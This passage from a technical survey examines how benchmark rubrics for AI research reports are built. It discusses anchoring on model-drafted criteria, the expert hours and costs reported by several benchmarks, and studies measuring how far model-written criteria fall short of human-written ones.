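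Some of the returned tasks may have been easy for the system, so the high rate of return doesn't mean that almost half of the rubrics were poor. Making the rubric for an easy task stricter would add demands that a good answer doesn't need. An expert who gets such a task back should be willing to change the question and leave sound criteria alone.

### The anchoring objection

Sharma and colleagues did not start from a model's draft, mainly to avoid anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. They raise this objection to LiveResearchBench, another benchmark of research reports, for which a model wrote the rubrics and people reviewed them. Li and colleagues raise the same objection to LiveResearchBench and two other benchmarks. Neither group tests the objection, and it also applies to DeepResearch Bench II, whose experts start from a list written by a model.

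A person writing a rubric has to ask what a good answer needs, while a reviewer arguably faces a different question, which is whether each criterion is acceptable. Given 70 plausible criteria, the reviewer will usually accept each one. The reviewer will notice clear errors, but may never consider what else could have been on the list, or whether a subject with 38 criteria deserves five. Basing the criteria on an expert article reduces the risk that they are false. It helps less with selection, because the model still chooses which part of the article to use and what to take from it.

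A draft can also help by reminding people of things they might forget if they started from nothing. Human drafts can anchor reviewers too, so the second and third reviewers in ResearchRubrics are still exposed to this problem, although the first writer isn't.

*The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter et al., 2024) describes an experiment that resembles rubric drafting. Four policy experts read transcripts of interviews about AI policy in India and listed the topics they found. Two worked unaided, and two were given a list of 22 topics from GPT-4 and transcripts it had labelled. The unaided experts found 14 and 21 topics, with eight in common, and their joint list had 27. The experts with the model's list found 14 and 12, mostly taken from that list, and their joint list had only 12. They spent most of their effort grouping and removing the model's topics and seldom added their own.

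The contrast between 27 and 12 exaggerates the effect of the draft. The aided experts had six topics in common, so combining their lists without cuts would have given 20. They cut these to 12, while the unaided pair kept everything. More than half of the difference therefore arose when the pairs merged their lists, and with one pair in each condition, that part could reflect the habits of two people. The unaided experts weren't thorough individually, since one found only about half of the topics on their joint list.

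The evidence is clearer on what the model left out. All four experts later agreed on a final list of 20 topics. The model's list covered 15 of them in some form but omitted civil society advocacy, transportation, policy institutions, policing and surveillance, and academia. Most of these were minor, but civil society advocacy accounted for 16.4% of the topic coverage in the first set of interviews. Choi and colleagues also found the model's topics broader and less distinct than the experts'. A rubric drafted this way would have a serious omission, and reviewers who mainly group and delete items wouldn't repair it.

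In a second stage, the same experts assigned the 20 agreed topics to paragraphs of new interviews. Each worked on one transcript with the model's suggestions and another without. They assigned 44% of the model's labels when they couldn't see its suggestions, but accepted 71% when they could, and worked more than twice as fast. Because every transcript was labeled both with and without suggestions, differences between the transcripts don't explain the change.

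In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested a similar labelling task with a much larger group, asking 410 crowdworkers to label excerpts from community conversations. Half of the excerpts came from New York conversations about health and vaccination during the pandemic, and half from Boston conversations about local issues before a mayoral election. Some workers saw no suggestions. Others saw a model's labels as text, with or without a note that they came from AI, or found them already highlighted. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

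The workers who saw suggestions followed them strongly enough to change the overall distribution of labels, and felt more confident. They were no faster, taking 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt in the main experiment compared with 54 without suggestions, though they also had to answer an extra question about the suggestions. They still paid attention, failing simple comprehension checks no more often than the other workers. So a reviewer can be careful, take plenty of time and still move towards the model's answer. This weakens the argument that an hour per query rules out undue influence on NIST's assessors.

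Schroeder and colleagues also found that the model scored better when they evaluated it against the assisted labels, which it had helped to produce. Rubrics could have the same problem if reviewers leave the drafting model's choice of content mostly unchanged, because systems built on that model may tend to include the same content.

Both experiments used tasks with several defensible answers, so they apply to some decisions about rubrics more than others. They apply less to factual questions such as whether van Mensch became a professor in 2006, which an annotator can check against the article whatever the draft says. They also apply less to finding duplicates and contradictions. Deciding whether a criterion is essential, how many criteria a subject deserves and what is missing is much more like choosing topics, and DeepResearch Bench II leaves these decisions to its experts. Its experts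 differ from the people in the experiments because they know their fields better than crowdworkers and have the source article to hand. The article helps them find errors in the draft, but it can also anchor them, because anything its author left out is likely to be missing from the draft too.

The evidence from TREC is more reassuring. The edited and handwritten lists had almost the same number of nuggets, whereas the policy experts' lists were much shorter when they started from a draft. Starting from a draft also didn't seem to make the TREC assessors grade more like the model. The assessors and the model agreed that an answer fully supported a nugget, or didn't support it at all, in 71% of cases with edited nuggets and 76% with handwritten ones.

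The draft that Pradeep and colleagues prepared may have helped because it left decisions to the assessors. They had to cut 30 nuggets to a list that ended up at about 14, and without importance labels they had to judge for themselves which were vital. DeepResearch Bench II gives its reviewers a draft that is already meant to be the finished rubric, so they can approve it without making those choices. A simple safeguard would be to ask an expert to write down the main points of a good answer before opening the draft. This would also show which of those points the model had missed.

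## How many hours of human work does a rubric take?

Asking experts to write down their own points before they see a draft would take more of their time, which is expensive. Li and colleagues report more than 400 hours of expert refinement for DeepResearch Bench II, or about three hours for each of its 132 tasks and two and a half minutes for each of its 9,430 criteria. Sharma and colleagues did not use a model to write any of the criteria for ResearchRubrics. They report more than 2,800 hours for 101 prompts and 2,593 criteria, or about 28 hours per prompt and 65 minutes per criterion.

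On these figures, starting from a model's draft appears to cut the human time per criterion by a factor of about 25. Some of that reduction is probably real, but the two totals cover different work, and the criteria differ in size.

Four other benchmark papers give enough detail to compare. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can replicate machine-learning papers from scratch. Its developers wrote each rubric with one of the original paper's authors. For *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), professionals in chemistry, physics, finance and consulting set tasks from their own fields and wrote the criteria without a model. GPT-5 drafted the criteria for *LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2025), and people then checked them. Experts again wrote the criteria for *LifeSearch* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of everyday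 and professional questions from Tencent.

| Benchmark | Who drafts the criteria | Hours reported | Hours per task | Minutes per criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench II | Model | 400+ | 400 ÷ 132 = 3.0 | 400 × 60 ÷ 9,430 = 2.5 |
| PaperBench | Two engineers | "Many tens" per rubric | 50–100 (assumed) | 50–100 × 60 ÷ 416 = 7–14 |
| ProfBench | One expert | 10–20 per task | 10–20 | 10–20 × 60 ÷ 30.6 = 20–39 |
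| LiveResearchBench | Model | 1,500+ | 1,500 ÷ 100 = 15.0 | Unknown |
| ResearchRubrics | One person | 2,800+ | 2,800 ÷ 101 = 27.7 | 2,800 × 60 ÷ 2,593 = 65 |
| LifeSearch | Experts | 4,500+ | 4,500 ÷ 203 = 22.2 | 4,500 × 60 ÷ 4,014 = 67 |

The PaperBench figures are rough, because "many tens of hours" could mean 40 or 90. LiveResearchBench describes one checklist of nine items. If every checklist were that long, 15 hours per task would be 100 minutes per item, even though a model wrote the first draft.

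### What the hours include

The 400 hours for DeepResearch Bench II cover only the domain experts' work. They exclude the time annotators spent cleaning the drafts first and the time people spent searching for suitable articles and picking 132 by hand. Li and colleagues give no hours for either job. But the experts also revised the tasks, so not all of their time went on criteria.

ResearchRubrics gives one total, 2,800 hours, for the human labour behind the benchmark. That total presumably includes writing the prompts, which began as ideas from user forums, question-and-answer sites and brainstorming sessions. It may also include the grading that Sharma and colleagues used to compare judge models with people.

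It's also unclear how much of the question preparation is included in the 4,500 hours reported for LifeSearch. Wang, Jin and colleagues sometimes connect that figure with the criteria and sometimes with the whole benchmark. Crowd workers wrote the original requests, and experts then broke each one into two to four subtasks, added requirements and rewrote the result as a natural question. The same experts also wrote the criteria.

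The LifeSearch experts also had to find the answers. About 40% of the criteria name a particular value, event or document, and the experts checked such facts against authoritative sources. This research probably took much of the 67 minutes per criterion. In DeepResearch Bench II, the model copies the answers from the article into the criteria.

In LiveResearchBench, much of the work came before GPT-5 wrote any checklists. LiveResearchBench interviewed and surveyed users, hired experts to draft questions, and had experts refine the questions after two research systems had identified what was unclear. GPT-5 then wrote the checklists, and annotators marked each item as appropriate, inappropriate, valid but unnecessary, or in need of changes. A second group reviewed those decisions, a further check covered a sample of the results, and a third group of experts settled the remaining conflicts.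 Using a model to draft a checklist can't save much work if writing the draft by hand would have been a small part of the job.

### How finely the criteria are split

ResearchRubrics took 25 times as many hours per criterion as DeepResearch Bench II. It took about nine times as many hours per task, and the hours for DeepResearch Bench II are divided among 2.8 times as many criteria per task. Only the ninefold difference reflects a difference in reported work.

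For example, splitting the thirteen table-row criteria in the memory-circuit sample into 52 would cut the review time per criterion by three-quarters if the reviewer still checked the same cells in the same total time.

Many extracted criteria are also short facts, such as the title and year of a publication, which a reviewer can check against the article. The writers for ResearchRubrics also had to find unstated requirements and set weights. In ProfBench, writers had to write a justification for each criterion, and reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage.

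Hours per task are therefore a fairer comparison, and that gap is probably too large for the missing stages alone to explain. If choosing an article and cleaning the draft took eight hours for each task in DeepResearch Bench II, the total would rise to 11 hours per task, still well below the 28 for ResearchRubrics. Those two jobs would close the gap only if they took almost 25 hours per task, or about 3,260 hours in all, which is eight times what the experts spent.

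So the process probably saved human time, but the published figures don't show how much. They also don't show how much of the saving came from using a model and how much from starting with an expert's article.

### Work that someone else has already done

Li and colleagues say that experts typically spend weeks or months on reports like their source articles. If one article took four 40-hour weeks, its 160 hours would be over fifty times the three hours of expert refinement. The project didn't have to do this work because the articles already existed, but a team that couldn't find a suitable article would have to commission one or have its experts research the answer, as in LifeSearch.

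A rubric can be slow to write even when its source is finished. PaperBench has 20 rubrics, each describing what an agent must do to replicate a paper from a leading 2024 machine-learning conference, and each took several weeks to make. Two research engineers drafted each rubric, which then went through several rounds of internal review. One of the paper's original authors, working under a formal agreement, checked that the rubric was correct and answered questions about the methods and results, often over several more rounds. The engineers recorded the answers in an addendum for the agents. Starace and colleagues call this process the most time-consuming part of building the benchmark. They also had to recruit the paper authors, approaching 42 to get 20.

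The PaperBench team built each rubric as a tree, dividing a paper's main contributions into smaller criteria until a human expert could check a submission against each final one in under 15 minutes. This produced 8,316 final criteria, an average of 416 per paper, and about 2,900 branches above them. The team also weighted each item by its importance relative to others on the same branch.

Individual rubrics differ widely from the average. The shortest has 69 final criteria and the longest has 1,963. Of those 1,963, 1,815 check whether the agent's code has run particular experiments. If both rubrics had taken 50 hours, each criterion would have taken about 43 minutes in the shortest and a minute and a half in the longest. The longest rubric presumably repeats the same few checks across many experimental settings, so its writers could reuse the wording.

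PaperBench and DeepResearch Bench II both start from published expert work, and under the assumed hours, their time per criterion differs by about three- to sixfold. That is much less than 25-fold, which suggests that having a source saves a lot of time even without a model's draft. But this evidence is weak, because PaperBench also needs criteria about code and its long rubrics lower the time per criterion.

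In early 2025, Starace and colleagues found that models such as OpenAI's o1 were excellent at understanding and summarising papers but could not write a reliable rubric from start to finish. Model-written versions were also hard for people to review and correct because the rubrics were so complex.

### Time by stage

None of these projects reports separate hours for every stage of construction. Li and colleagues come closest to isolating the hours for one stage, expert refinement, but they don't divide those hours among checking criteria, discussing them and adding missing ones.

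| Stage | Published time |
|---|---|
| Finding source articles | None |
| Writing the task | Only within larger totals |
| Drafting criteria by hand | Only within larger totals |
| Cleaning a model's draft | None |
| Expert refinement of a model's draft | About 3 hours per task in DeepResearch Bench II |

In ProfBench, where the criteria are written by hand, one annotator spends 10 to 20 hours on a task, which includes writing the prompt, writing the criteria and grading three answers. Each task has about 31 criteria, so the grading takes about 92 verdicts, each with a brief written reason. If a verdict took one to two minutes, grading would take between an hour and a half and three hours, leaving roughly 7 to 18 hours for the prompt and the criteria. The reviewers' time appears to be extra, since Wang, Jung and colleagues give the 10 to 20 hours for the annotator alone.

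*FinancialAuditBench* (2026) divided the work more like DeepResearch Bench II. A senior auditor wrote sample rubrics for the core areas of an audit, and a model extended their structure to the other tasks. Certified accountants then tried the resulting rubrics on several models' answers and revised them. Auditors spent a little over 1,100 hours on the benchmark, but that total includes building the underlying data, generating tasks and preparing the correct answers. It doesn't separate out the time spent correcting the model's rubrics, which would be the most useful figure for anyone considering this approach.

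### Head counts and pay

Some projects report how many people took part instead of how long they worked. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 legal and financial professionals produced 1,100 tasks with 19,356 criteria, an average of six tasks and 106 criteria per person. A second expert reviewed and edited each author's work. An independent expert then marked every criterion as valid or not, and agreement was 93.9%.

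The rates from ProfBench can convert these numbers into hours, but the resulting estimates aren't reliable enough to use as a budget. At 20 to 39 minutes per criterion, PRBench would have taken about 6,300 to 12,700 hours. At 10 to 20 hours per task, it would have taken 11,000 to 22,000. The second estimate is much higher because a PRBench task has only about 18 criteria, compared with 31 in ProfBench.

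Pay is even harder to compare. Wang, Jung and colleagues say their annotators often earned more per hour than a full-time job in their field would pay, but give no rate. *JudgmentBench* (2026), a study of ways to grade legal work, paid most of the annotators it recruited through the data company Snorkel AI between $100 and $150 an hour. At those rates, the expert refinement of DeepResearch Bench II would have cost $40,000 to $60,000, or about $300 to $450 per task, and all the labour for ResearchRubrics $280,000 to $420,000, or about $2,800 to $4,200 per task. A PaperBench rubric that took 50 to 100 hours would have cost $5,000 to $15,000.

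These amounts show the scale of the work, not what the projects spent. Lawyers may earn more than many of the other people involved, and some experts get no extra pay. The law-firm participants in JudgmentBench worked through their firms' pro bono programmes. The six specialists who wrote the rubrics for *ARISE-RL* (2026), a training method for AI agents, were in-house colleagues who received no outside payment. A project's annotation budget wouldn't include the cost of their time.

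Model costs are small by comparison. Several rounds of the self-evaluation filter, at about 25 cents per round, would cost less than one minute of an expert's time at these rates.

### What a reviewer can check in two and a half minutes

The experts for DeepResearch Bench II had less than two and a half minutes to examine each criterion, because they had other work to do in the same three hours. If the source passage is 10,000 words long and an expert reads 240 words a minute, reading it once takes about 42 minutes, which leaves just under two minutes for each of the 71 criteria. Li and colleagues also count discussion in the 400 hours, and if two experts examined every criterion, each had half as much time for it.

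Two minutes is enough to read a one-line criterion, find the relevant figure in an article the expert has just read, and compare the two. A specialist can often tell at once whether the fact matters. But two minutes is seldom enough to trace a claim to its original source, or to search the web for evidence that a figure is publicly available, which the experts were supposed to confirm for every recall criterion. It's not enough to go through the standard histories of museology and settle whether the "second-generation museologist" criterion tests any analysis.

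Experts can divide their time unevenly. At the average rate, an expert would spend about 3.8 hours on the van Mensch sample, which has 89 criteria. If the expert checked the 38 bibliography entries against the article at 20 seconds each, that would leave just over four minutes for each of the other 51 criteria. This works well for checking accuracy, but an expert moving that quickly through the bibliography is unlikely to ask whether it deserves 38 criteria.

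If one criterion in five needed five minutes of rewriting, corrections would take an average of one minute per criterion, leaving a minute and a half for everything else. One in five is an optimistic guess compared with ProfBench, although its reviewers saw first drafts and the experts here received drafts that annotators had already cleaned.

NIST's assessors worked at a similar pace on much simpler items. They spent an hour on each query, which is two minutes for each draft nugget, or just over four for each one they kept. If the experts for DeepResearch Bench II also removed many criteria, they had even less time for each one they considered.

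Experts have to look for omissions within the same three hours. If they spent half an hour per task listing the main points of a good answer before opening the draft, this would add 66 hours across the 132 tasks to the 400 that Li and colleagues report, an increase of about a sixth.

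## How close do model-written criteria come to human ones?

The easiest way to save expert hours would be to let a model write the criteria and skip the human review. The loss in quality would depend on how far the model's criteria fall short of a person's. Researchers have measured this gap in several ways, with very different results.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison in *RubricBench*. They showed a judge model two answers to the same request and recorded how often it picked the one that people preferred, which guessing would do 50% of the time. Only the criteria changed between conditions. Gemini 3 Flash picked the preferred answer in 58.0% of pairs when it wrote its own criteria, and in 85.3% when it used criteria from human annotators.

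### Pairs in which polish misleads

The benchmark has 1,147 pairs from existing collections of preference data. General chat makes up 36.5% of them, coding and STEM questions about 24% each, and the rest test instruction following and safety. Most pairs in such collections are easy, so Zhang and colleagues kept only those that met at least one of three conditions:

- The request makes several demands, some of them unstated. An explanation of blockchain for someone's grandparents should avoid jargon, for example, even if the request doesn't forbid it.
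- The worse answer looks better, because it is at least one and a half times as long, has neater formatting or sounds more expert.
- The final answers alone don't settle which response is better, and judge models' reasoning about the pair shows at least two distinct errors.

Nine annotators, a mix of practitioners and PhD candidates, wrote the human criteria. For each request, two of them each independently listed two to ten yes-or-no criteria. They saw only the request, so they couldn't fit the criteria to the better answer. A senior reviewer then merged the two lists, keeping what both supported and removing anything subjective or inessential. Most final lists have four to six criteria.

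The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each judge picked the preferred answer.

| Judge | Human criteria | Own criteria | Human minus own | No criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.4 | 46.7 | 26.7 | 40.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84.9 | 57.8 | 27.1 | 38.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 82.9 | 54.6 | 28.3 | 51.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.7 | 56.4 | 28.3 | 52.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.3 | 58.0 | 27.3 | 56.4 |
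| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.5 | 60.4 | 22.1 | 57.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 84.2 | 59.3 | 24.9 | 56.9 |

Human criteria cut Gemini 3 Flash's share of wrong verdicts from 42.0% to 14.7%, while its own criteria hardly helped. Apart from DeepSeek, which started far below chance, no judge gained more than 6.5 points from writing its own criteria.

Even that small gain is doubtful. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, ran the same pairs with a different prompt. GPT-5.4 scored 61.1% without criteria and 60.3% with criteria it wrote itself. Five other judges averaged 57.4% and 57.3%. These figures don't show how the stronger models released since then would do.

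To find out whether weak judging was the cause, Zhang and colleagues had two people judge 100 of the pairs. These judges picked the preferred answer 92% of the time with the human criteria, but only 61% of the time when they had to follow Gemini's criteria. Gemini scored 83% and 54% on the same pairs. So with bad criteria, even careful people make almost as many mistakes as a model. But the test didn't include judging without criteria, so the 92% doesn't show how much the human criteria helped.

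### More attempts from the same model

Zhang and colleagues found that pooling more rubrics for each request didn't improve a model's criteria. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% with four sampled rubrics to 46.8% with 32, and Gemini 3 Flash's stayed between 56.7% and 57.5%. Having the model revise its criteria didn't help either. Gemini's accuracy rose from 58.0% to 58.6% after one extra round and fell to 58.2% after another, while GPT-4o-mini's fell by a point over the two rounds.

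Adding human criteria did help. With only two, picked at random from the list, Gemini scored 75.4%, 17 points higher than with a complete list from the model. With eight, it scored 85.3%. Repeated sampling seems to reword the same ideas and still miss the requirement that decides the case.

Pipelines that test their drafts have also done poorly on these pairs. *Rubricon* compares six ways of generating criteria automatically, and their accuracy ranges from 52.4% to 59.8%. These percentages cover only the pairs in which the two answers' scores differed by more than 0.10, so they aren't directly comparable with the ones above.

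### Criteria that reverse the verdict

One request in RubricBench asks for Java code that converts any SQL query into a query for MongoDB, a database with a different query language, and handles "all the cases". No program of reasonable size could do this. The human criteria require the answer to state this limitation, define which queries it supports, and include code for those.

The model's criteria require full coverage, as well as a parsing library and a design pattern that the user never mentioned. One answer is a partial converter presented as handling everything. The other explains that full conversion isn't feasible and offers a limited version. The human criteria favour the second answer, but the model's criteria favour the first, because an honest answer can't meet the requirement for full coverage.

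Another user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years but doesn't give an interest rate. The human criteria require the response to ask for the rate and not to calculate with a guessed one. The model's criteria check the arithmetic, so the answer that assumes 3% scores highest.

The same problem makes safety the worst category. When a user asks for a fetishistic description of a real celebrity, the human criteria require a refusal, while the model's criteria check that the description is detailed. On safety pairs, Gemini 3 Flash scored 25.3% with its own criteria, which is so far below chance that they must usually have favored the wrong answer. It scored 91.3% with human criteria.

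The model's criteria are specific and easy to check, but they are written as if the request should be taken at face value, even when a sensible person would question it, so better wording wouldn't fix any of these lists.

### Matching the lists item by item

Zhang and colleagues also compared the criteria themselves, using two measures:

recall = human criteria that match a generated one / all human criteria

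"hallucination" rate = generated criteria that match no human one / all generated criteria

A language model judged whether generated criteria matched human-written ones. To match, two criteria had to check the same thing, and the generated one couldn't be much broader. On a sample of 200 generated criteria, the model agreed with human experts 79% of the time.

The table covers three methods described earlier and two others. OpenRubrics sorts its criteria by importance and adds likely pitfalls, and Auto-Rubric derives general criteria from preference data.

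| Method | Criteria per request | Recall | "Hallucination" rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 54.1% |
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% | 74.1% |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4% | 76.2% |
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% | 68.7% |
| OpenRubrics | 15.4 | 47.5% | 72.6% |

The best method still missed almost half of the human criteria. CheckEval may have done best because it starts from questions that people supply.

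The second measure, the "hallucination" rate, has a misleading name, because an unmatched criterion isn't necessarily false or useless. The annotators deliberately wrote short lists of essentials. If a human list has five criteria and a model's list has 15, with no duplicates, the rate would be 67% even if the model found all five, because the other ten would have no match. OpenRubrics, with about 15 criteria per list, has a rate of 72.6%, much of which may be due to the length of its lists.

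A separate test in the same paper supports this reading. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how necessary each criterion was to the user's request, from 1 (irrelevant or invented) to 5 (essential). Model-written criteria averaged 3.68 and human ones 3.83. Haiku gave the lowest rating to 17.9% of the model-written criteria, far less than the share without a match, and to 10.1% of the human ones. Model-written criteria were also more often both strict and unnecessary (13.7%, against 8.4% of human ones), as with the demand for a particular parsing library.

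### When a judge has the right criteria and still errs

Judges given human criteria still got at least about 15% of the pairs wrong. Zhang and colleagues traced some of these errors to how the judge applied the criteria. In one case, a criterion required a complete function that the user could paste into a game's code. The judge noted that one answer lacked one, but chose that answer anyway because it explained the problem better.

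In another case, the criteria required a real quarterback from the National Football League and a script in screenplay format. One answer was a screenplay about an invented player. The other featured a real player, but in a college setting, and wasn't a screenplay. The judge chose the first answer on the grounds that it met four of the five criteria. Zhang and colleagues count this as an error because both requirements were essential. But an unweighted rubric score also just counts the criteria met, so the error is partly due to a list that can't mark a criterion as essential.

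In a third pair, on how much water to drink, both responses met every criterion. The judge then made up an extra criterion to separate them.

These errors also include the SQL request. The judge prefers code that compiles but has only comments in place of the conversion. In the case described earlier, the preferred answer was a limited version that worked. Either these are different answers or the two accounts conflict about which one is better.

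### How much of the gap comes from the choice of pairs?

Human criteria may not improve verdicts elsewhere by the 27 points seen on RubricBench, because its pairs are deliberately hard. The third condition seems to select pairs that judge models already reason about badly, which helps explain why two judges without criteria scored around 40%, well below chance.

Ordinary preference tests leave much less room for improvement. On three of them, Sun and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B averaged 87.0% without any criteria, so even perfect criteria could add only 13 points. Its own criteria lowered the average to 78.5%. The survey by Chen and colleagues cites a similar result from Shen and colleagues, in which simple model-written rubrics cut GPT-4o's accuracy on another test, JudgeBench, from 55.6% to 42.9%. The size of the gap therefore depends on the pairs being judged, but self-written criteria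 are also weak outside RubricBench.

Two people wrote criteria for each human list, and a third merged them. Spot checks on safety and reasoning tasks then tested whether the criteria separated good answers from bad. The table therefore compares an automatic prompt with this whole process, rather than with one person's work.

The human criteria and the human preferences may also share assumptions. The annotators couldn't tailor a criterion to one pair of answers, because they hadn't seen the answers, but they may have the same general tastes as the people who chose the preferred ones. For the savings question, for example, many users would be happy with an answer that stated its assumption of 3% and gave a figure. If both groups think an assistant should ask first, the human criteria will predict the preferred answer without being better in any other way. They are still the right criteria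 for a developer who wants to know what such people prefer.

Every list of criteria in RubricBench comes from the request alone. The results therefore don't apply directly to DeepResearch Bench II, whose drafting model works from an expert's article.

### Models that write and apply general criteria

*Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) reports results that look much better for models. In its test, GER-Eval, five models wrote criteria for four kinds of text: chatbot answers, casual dialogue, news summaries and summaries of biomedical papers. Each model wrote about five to eight criteria for a whole dataset and then used them to score texts. The criteria were qualities such as coherence or relevance, each scored on a scale, rather than yes-or-no requirements for one request. The models are also old, with GPT-4o the strongest.

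In just under half of GER-Eval's 40 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, at least 80% of the model's distinct criteria matched a human one. Across all combinations, the share ranged from 20% to 100%. RubricBench's figures imply that only 24% to 46% of generated criteria have a match. The results probably differ mainly because almost anyone asked to judge a summary will mention coherence, while few will think of a particular hidden demand in a particular request. GER-Eval's measure also doesn't account for human criteria that the model left out.

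Siro and colleagues then tested whether models apply criteria consistently, by comparing scores given with and without worked examples in the prompt. Averaged over the five models and four datasets, the two sets of scores agreed 69% of the time with a model's own criteria and 71% of the time with human criteria. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that models interpret their own criteria better than human ones.

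Consistent scores are not necessarily right. When the models applied human criteria to casual dialogue, their scores correlated with people's scores at about 0.8. On biomedical summaries, the highest correlation for any model was 0.30. *Accuracy* and *terminology use* are easy criteria to name, but a judge has to know some biomedicine to apply them. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that rewording rubrics for clarity, without using human labels, made judge models agree more with one another but not with people.

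GER-Eval also tested whether one model could use another's criteria. When different models scored dialogue with Llama's criteria, their agreement was between 0.73 and 0.81 on a measure where 1 is perfect. For biomedical summaries, agreement was below 0.2 with criteria from either Llama or GPT-4o. Given the dialogue results, the survey by Chen and colleagues goes too far in taking GER-Eval as evidence against writing a rubric once and using it with every model. The biomedical results are a better argument for content-bearing criteria, which would supply the knowledge that the judges lacked.

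### Editing an answer to compare two rubrics

In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) compared model-written rubrics with the physician-written ones for 105 HealthBench questions. Three models of different sizes wrote the new rubrics: Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Claude Opus 5. Skalnes and colleagues weighted all criteria equally and reworded the negative ones as positive ones.

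They first tried four existing measures, including criterion matching and the correlation between scores. On a scale where 1 is best, all three models scored between 0.3 and 0.75 on every measure, and most differences between models were too small to be reliable. The matching score depended heavily on the definition of a match. It was around 0.5 when a model rated how similar two criteria were, but as low as 0.1 when one criterion had to logically imply the other.

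Their own method works by changing answers. It starts with an ordinary answer from GPT-5.6 Terra. The same model edits the answer as little as possible until it meets every criterion in one rubric, and a judge model then grades the edited answer against the other rubric. If the two rubrics reward the same things, the second score should rise as well:

transfer = net gain in criteria met on the other rubric / criteria the original answer failed on it

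The reverse test is to edit the answer until it fails every criterion in one rubric, then measure how many of the criteria it originally met in the other rubric are lost, as a share. Suppose an answer meets six of the ten criteria in the physicians' rubric. If editing it to satisfy the model's rubric raises the number met to seven, it has gained one of the four it was missing, so the transfer is 25%. If editing the original answer to fail the model's rubric lowers the number met to two, it has lost four of its six, or 67%.

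| Edit to the answer | Effect on the other rubric |
|---|---|
| Meet all model-written criteria | Gains 11% of missing physicians' criteria with Opus 5's rubrics; no clear gain with the other two |
| Fail all model-written criteria | Loses 55–70% of the physicians' criteria it met |
| Meet all physicians' criteria | Clear gain only on Qwen's rubrics |
| Fail all physicians' criteria | Loses 40–65% of the model-written criteria it met |

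So an answer that gets worse by one rubric usually gets worse by the other, but one that improves by the model's rubric hardly improves by the physicians'. Skalnes and colleagues conclude that model-written rubrics are more useful for detecting a decline in quality than as a training target. A developer who trained a model until it met every criterion from Opus 5 might fix only about one in nine of the faults that physicians would find.

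Part of this contrast comes from the size of the edits. To make an answer fail all the model-written criteria, the editing model added or removed 339 words on average and cut the answer to 42% of its length. To make it meet them all, it changed only 78 words. An answer that loses more than half its text will fail many criteria on any rubric.

A second experiment reduces this problem by editing for one criterion at a time. Between 82% and 87% of edits that made an answer meet a model-written criterion did not raise its score on the physicians' rubric, while 47% to 57% of edits that made it fail one did not lower that score. The edits that made an answer fail were still about twice as large as those that made it pass (63 words against 29), but they shortened the answer by only 8%. The difference between the two kinds of edit therefore looks real, though smaller than the results for whole rubrics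 suggest.

A likely explanation is that both rubrics contain the obvious requirements, which a strong model's answer already meets, but differ on the less obvious ones. On a similarity scale from 0 to 9, the generated criteria that the original answer met scored about 4.5 against the closest physician-written criterion, and those it failed scored about 3.5.

### Why the measures disagree

Each study has its own idea of what it means for criteria to be close to human ones.

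| Measure | What "close" means | Result for model-written criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on pairs | The judge picks the preferred answer as often as with human criteria | 22–28 points lower on RubricBench |
| Matching specific criteria | The two lists contain the same requirements | 26–54% of human criteria found |
| Matching general qualities | The model's criteria have human counterparts | 20–100% in GER-Eval |
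| Ranking answers | Both rubrics put several systems' answers in the same order | Average correlation of 0.43 at best |
| Editing answers | An improvement by one rubric is an improvement by the other | At most 11% of missing criteria gained |

The ranking figure comes from *Rubricon*, which scored eight models' answers to each task. Its own method had the highest correlation with expert rubrics, ranging from 0.385 on consumer questions to 0.516 on legal and financial ones.

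These measures can give different results for the same two lists. Suppose the model and the physicians each list two criteria for the woman in labour at a rural health post. Both lists require urgent transfer. The model's list also requires monitoring of the baby, while the physicians' list requires advice to raise her hips if the cord comes out first.

Half of the criteria on each list also appear on the other. The two lists may still produce identical rankings of systems, because well-informed systems tend to give all three pieces of advice and poorly informed ones tend to give none. If an answer mentions only the urgent transfer, an edit to satisfy the model's list adds monitoring, which doesn't help on the physicians' list, so the transfer score is zero. An edit to fail the model's list removes the urgent transfer, the only physicians' criterion the answer had met, so the transfer score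 is 100%. Two answers that differ only in the advice about the cord get the same score on the model's list.

The right measure therefore depends on the purpose. A list of criteria can rank systems of very different ability and still be useless for choosing between two strong answers. It can also be a poor training target, because training pushes a model towards exactly what the list contains.

### Do human criteria deserve to be the standard?

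All of these measures treat the human criteria as correct, but HealthBench gives some reason to doubt that they are. It includes answers written by physicians, which *RubricRAG* used as examples of good answers. For bad answers, it had a small Qwen model reply to each question while following the criteria for unrelated questions. A sound rubric should nearly always score the physician's answer higher than the Qwen model's.

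When Skalnes and colleagues repeated this test, the physician's answer scored higher on the physicians' criteria only about 60% of the time. With 92 questions, the margin of error is about ten points either way. Ties count as failures, and weighting the criteria equally may have hidden some serious faults. The bad answers also weren't very bad, since the Qwen model met 41% of the physicians' criteria when it was following the wrong ones, compared with 58% normally. Stronger models given the same misleading instructions mostly lost only 9% to 13% of the criteria they would otherwise have met.

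The physicians' answers were also part of the problem, earning an average of 37% of the available points in *RubricRAG*'s test. *Rubricon* reports that physicians' answers don't score highly under the experts' rubrics, so it doesn't treat them as model answers. A doctor's reply may be sensible and still omit much of what another doctor would put on a checklist. The scores alone can't show whether the criteria require more than a good answer needs or the answers were poor.

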